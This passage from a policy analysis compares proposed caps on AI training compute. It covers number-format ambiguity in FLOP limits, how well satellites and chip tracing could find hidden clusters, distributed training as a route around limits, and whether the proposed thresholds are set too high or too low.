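They consider even 16 challenging to enforce, but they also say that the coalition might have to lower it to 8.

### When a rule leaves out the number format

The next table gives the number of chips that reach 10^20 FLOP/s, without sparsity. For a limit of 10^18, divide by 100.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
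|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 | – |
| B200 | 44,400 | 22,200 | 11,100 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 6,670 |

The limit varies with the number format, by a factor of two for the H100 and six for the GB300, so the ambiguity has grown with each chip generation. A rack of 72 GB300s has a peak of 1.8×10^17 FLOP/s in BF16, less than a fifth of Aguirre's reporting threshold, but 1.08×10^18 FLOP/s in FP4, which exceeds it.

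Aguirre's examples seem to mix number formats. He equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 B200s. The H100 figure is right in BF16, but 100 B200s reach 10^18 FLOP/s only if each performs 10^16 operations per second, which is close to the chip's speed in FP4, or in FP8 with sparsity. In BF16, it takes 444 B200s. A company with 200 B200s could not tell from these examples whether it had to report. Clark had the same problem when he priced the legal thresholds in 2024, and he chose BF16 for the A100 because that chip does not support FP8.

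If a speed limit doesn't specify a number format, it is also unclear how long the limit would delay a run. If the cap of 10^19 FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path* refers to BF16, it permits 4,000 GB300s. Training mostly in FP4 could make these chips up to 3.4 times as fast, which would cut the nine years to under three.

Scher and colleagues avoid most of this by fixing the format. They define an H100-equivalent as 989 TFLOP/s in FP16, or the equivalent in total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in export controls. For the total, they count the operations performed or their FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher. An FP8 operation therefore counts in full, as it does under the EU's rules, and an FP32 operation presumably counts double.

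Scher and colleagues' two limits still use different units. They measure a cluster by its 16-bit speed but count every 8-bit operation toward the training total, so unmonitored chips can approach the banned total twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16. Newer chips widen the gap. Six GB200s stay within the limits on speed and memory, and at 50% utilisation, with 85% of the arithmetic in FP4, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a year and a half instead of the two years that Scher and colleagues calculate for H100s.

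### Can inspectors find a cluster at the limit?

A speed limit is only useful if inspectors can find the clusters that exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, conclude that satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, which draw about 10 megawatts. They admit that their evidence is thin, because it comes from a single open analysis. In it, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

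The difference is mostly in the cooling equipment. The table lists their descriptions and the time each cluster would need at 35% of BF16 peak.

| Hidden H100s | What is visible from outside | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Air conditioning like that of many shops and offices; fits in a 12-metre container | 334 days | 9.2 years | 92 years |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and hotels | 33 days | 334 days | 9.2 years |
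| 10,000 | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant on an unusually small building | 3.3 days | 33 days | 334 days |
| 100,000 | Very hard to conceal | 8 hours | 3.3 days | 33 days |

The cap in *A Narrow Path*, at 10,100 H100s in BF16, is almost exactly the size below which satellites start to miss clusters. Its licensing threshold and the cluster thresholds in both other proposals are far lower. This matters most for the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, because 1,000 hidden chips could reach its banned total in a month. A lower limit is safer if everyone obeys it, but it is harder to verify. A ban at 10^27 FLOP is much easier to police, since even 10,000 hidden chips would need about nine years to reach that total.

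Besides using satellites, governments can look for hidden clusters by tracing who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. To find small clusters, Scher and colleagues would have governments check sales records, interview data-centre technicians, protect whistleblowers and order owners to declare their chips. This may work within a cooperative country, but it works much less well if the government itself is hiding the cluster. In that case, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

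Developers could also get around the limit by splitting a run among many small sites. At the speed of Llama's chips, about 21 sites with 16 H100s each could perform 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, if slow connections didn't delay them much. About 20 participants trained Covenant-72B over the internet, though most of them probably had slightly more than 16 H100-equivalents each. Scher and colleagues would prohibit such a network because they count chips working on the same job as one cluster, but inspectors would have to notice it first.

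### Too high or too low?

The objection that a limit is too low is strongest against Scher and colleagues. They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3×10^24, and they count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. They concede that their plan gives up useful AI and imposes costs on industry, but argue that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes, so the limit should be well below the level where danger seems likely. A 16-chip limit would also cover every supercomputer and many university clusters, whereas Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

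A limit of 10^27 FLOP may be too high. Aguirre admits that a compute limit probably won't prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. He proposes legal liability and safety rules for such systems and reserves the cap for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues reject waiting until a dangerous model exists, because it could do harm simply by running, and governments would then have to control how people use chips as well as how they train on them.

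Any fixed limit also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, the coalition would have to lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Aguirre's threshold of about 1,000 H100s would take a little over six years to fall to one. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as hardware, which is probably the most controversial part of their proposal. Without that restriction, they expect that consumer computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model.
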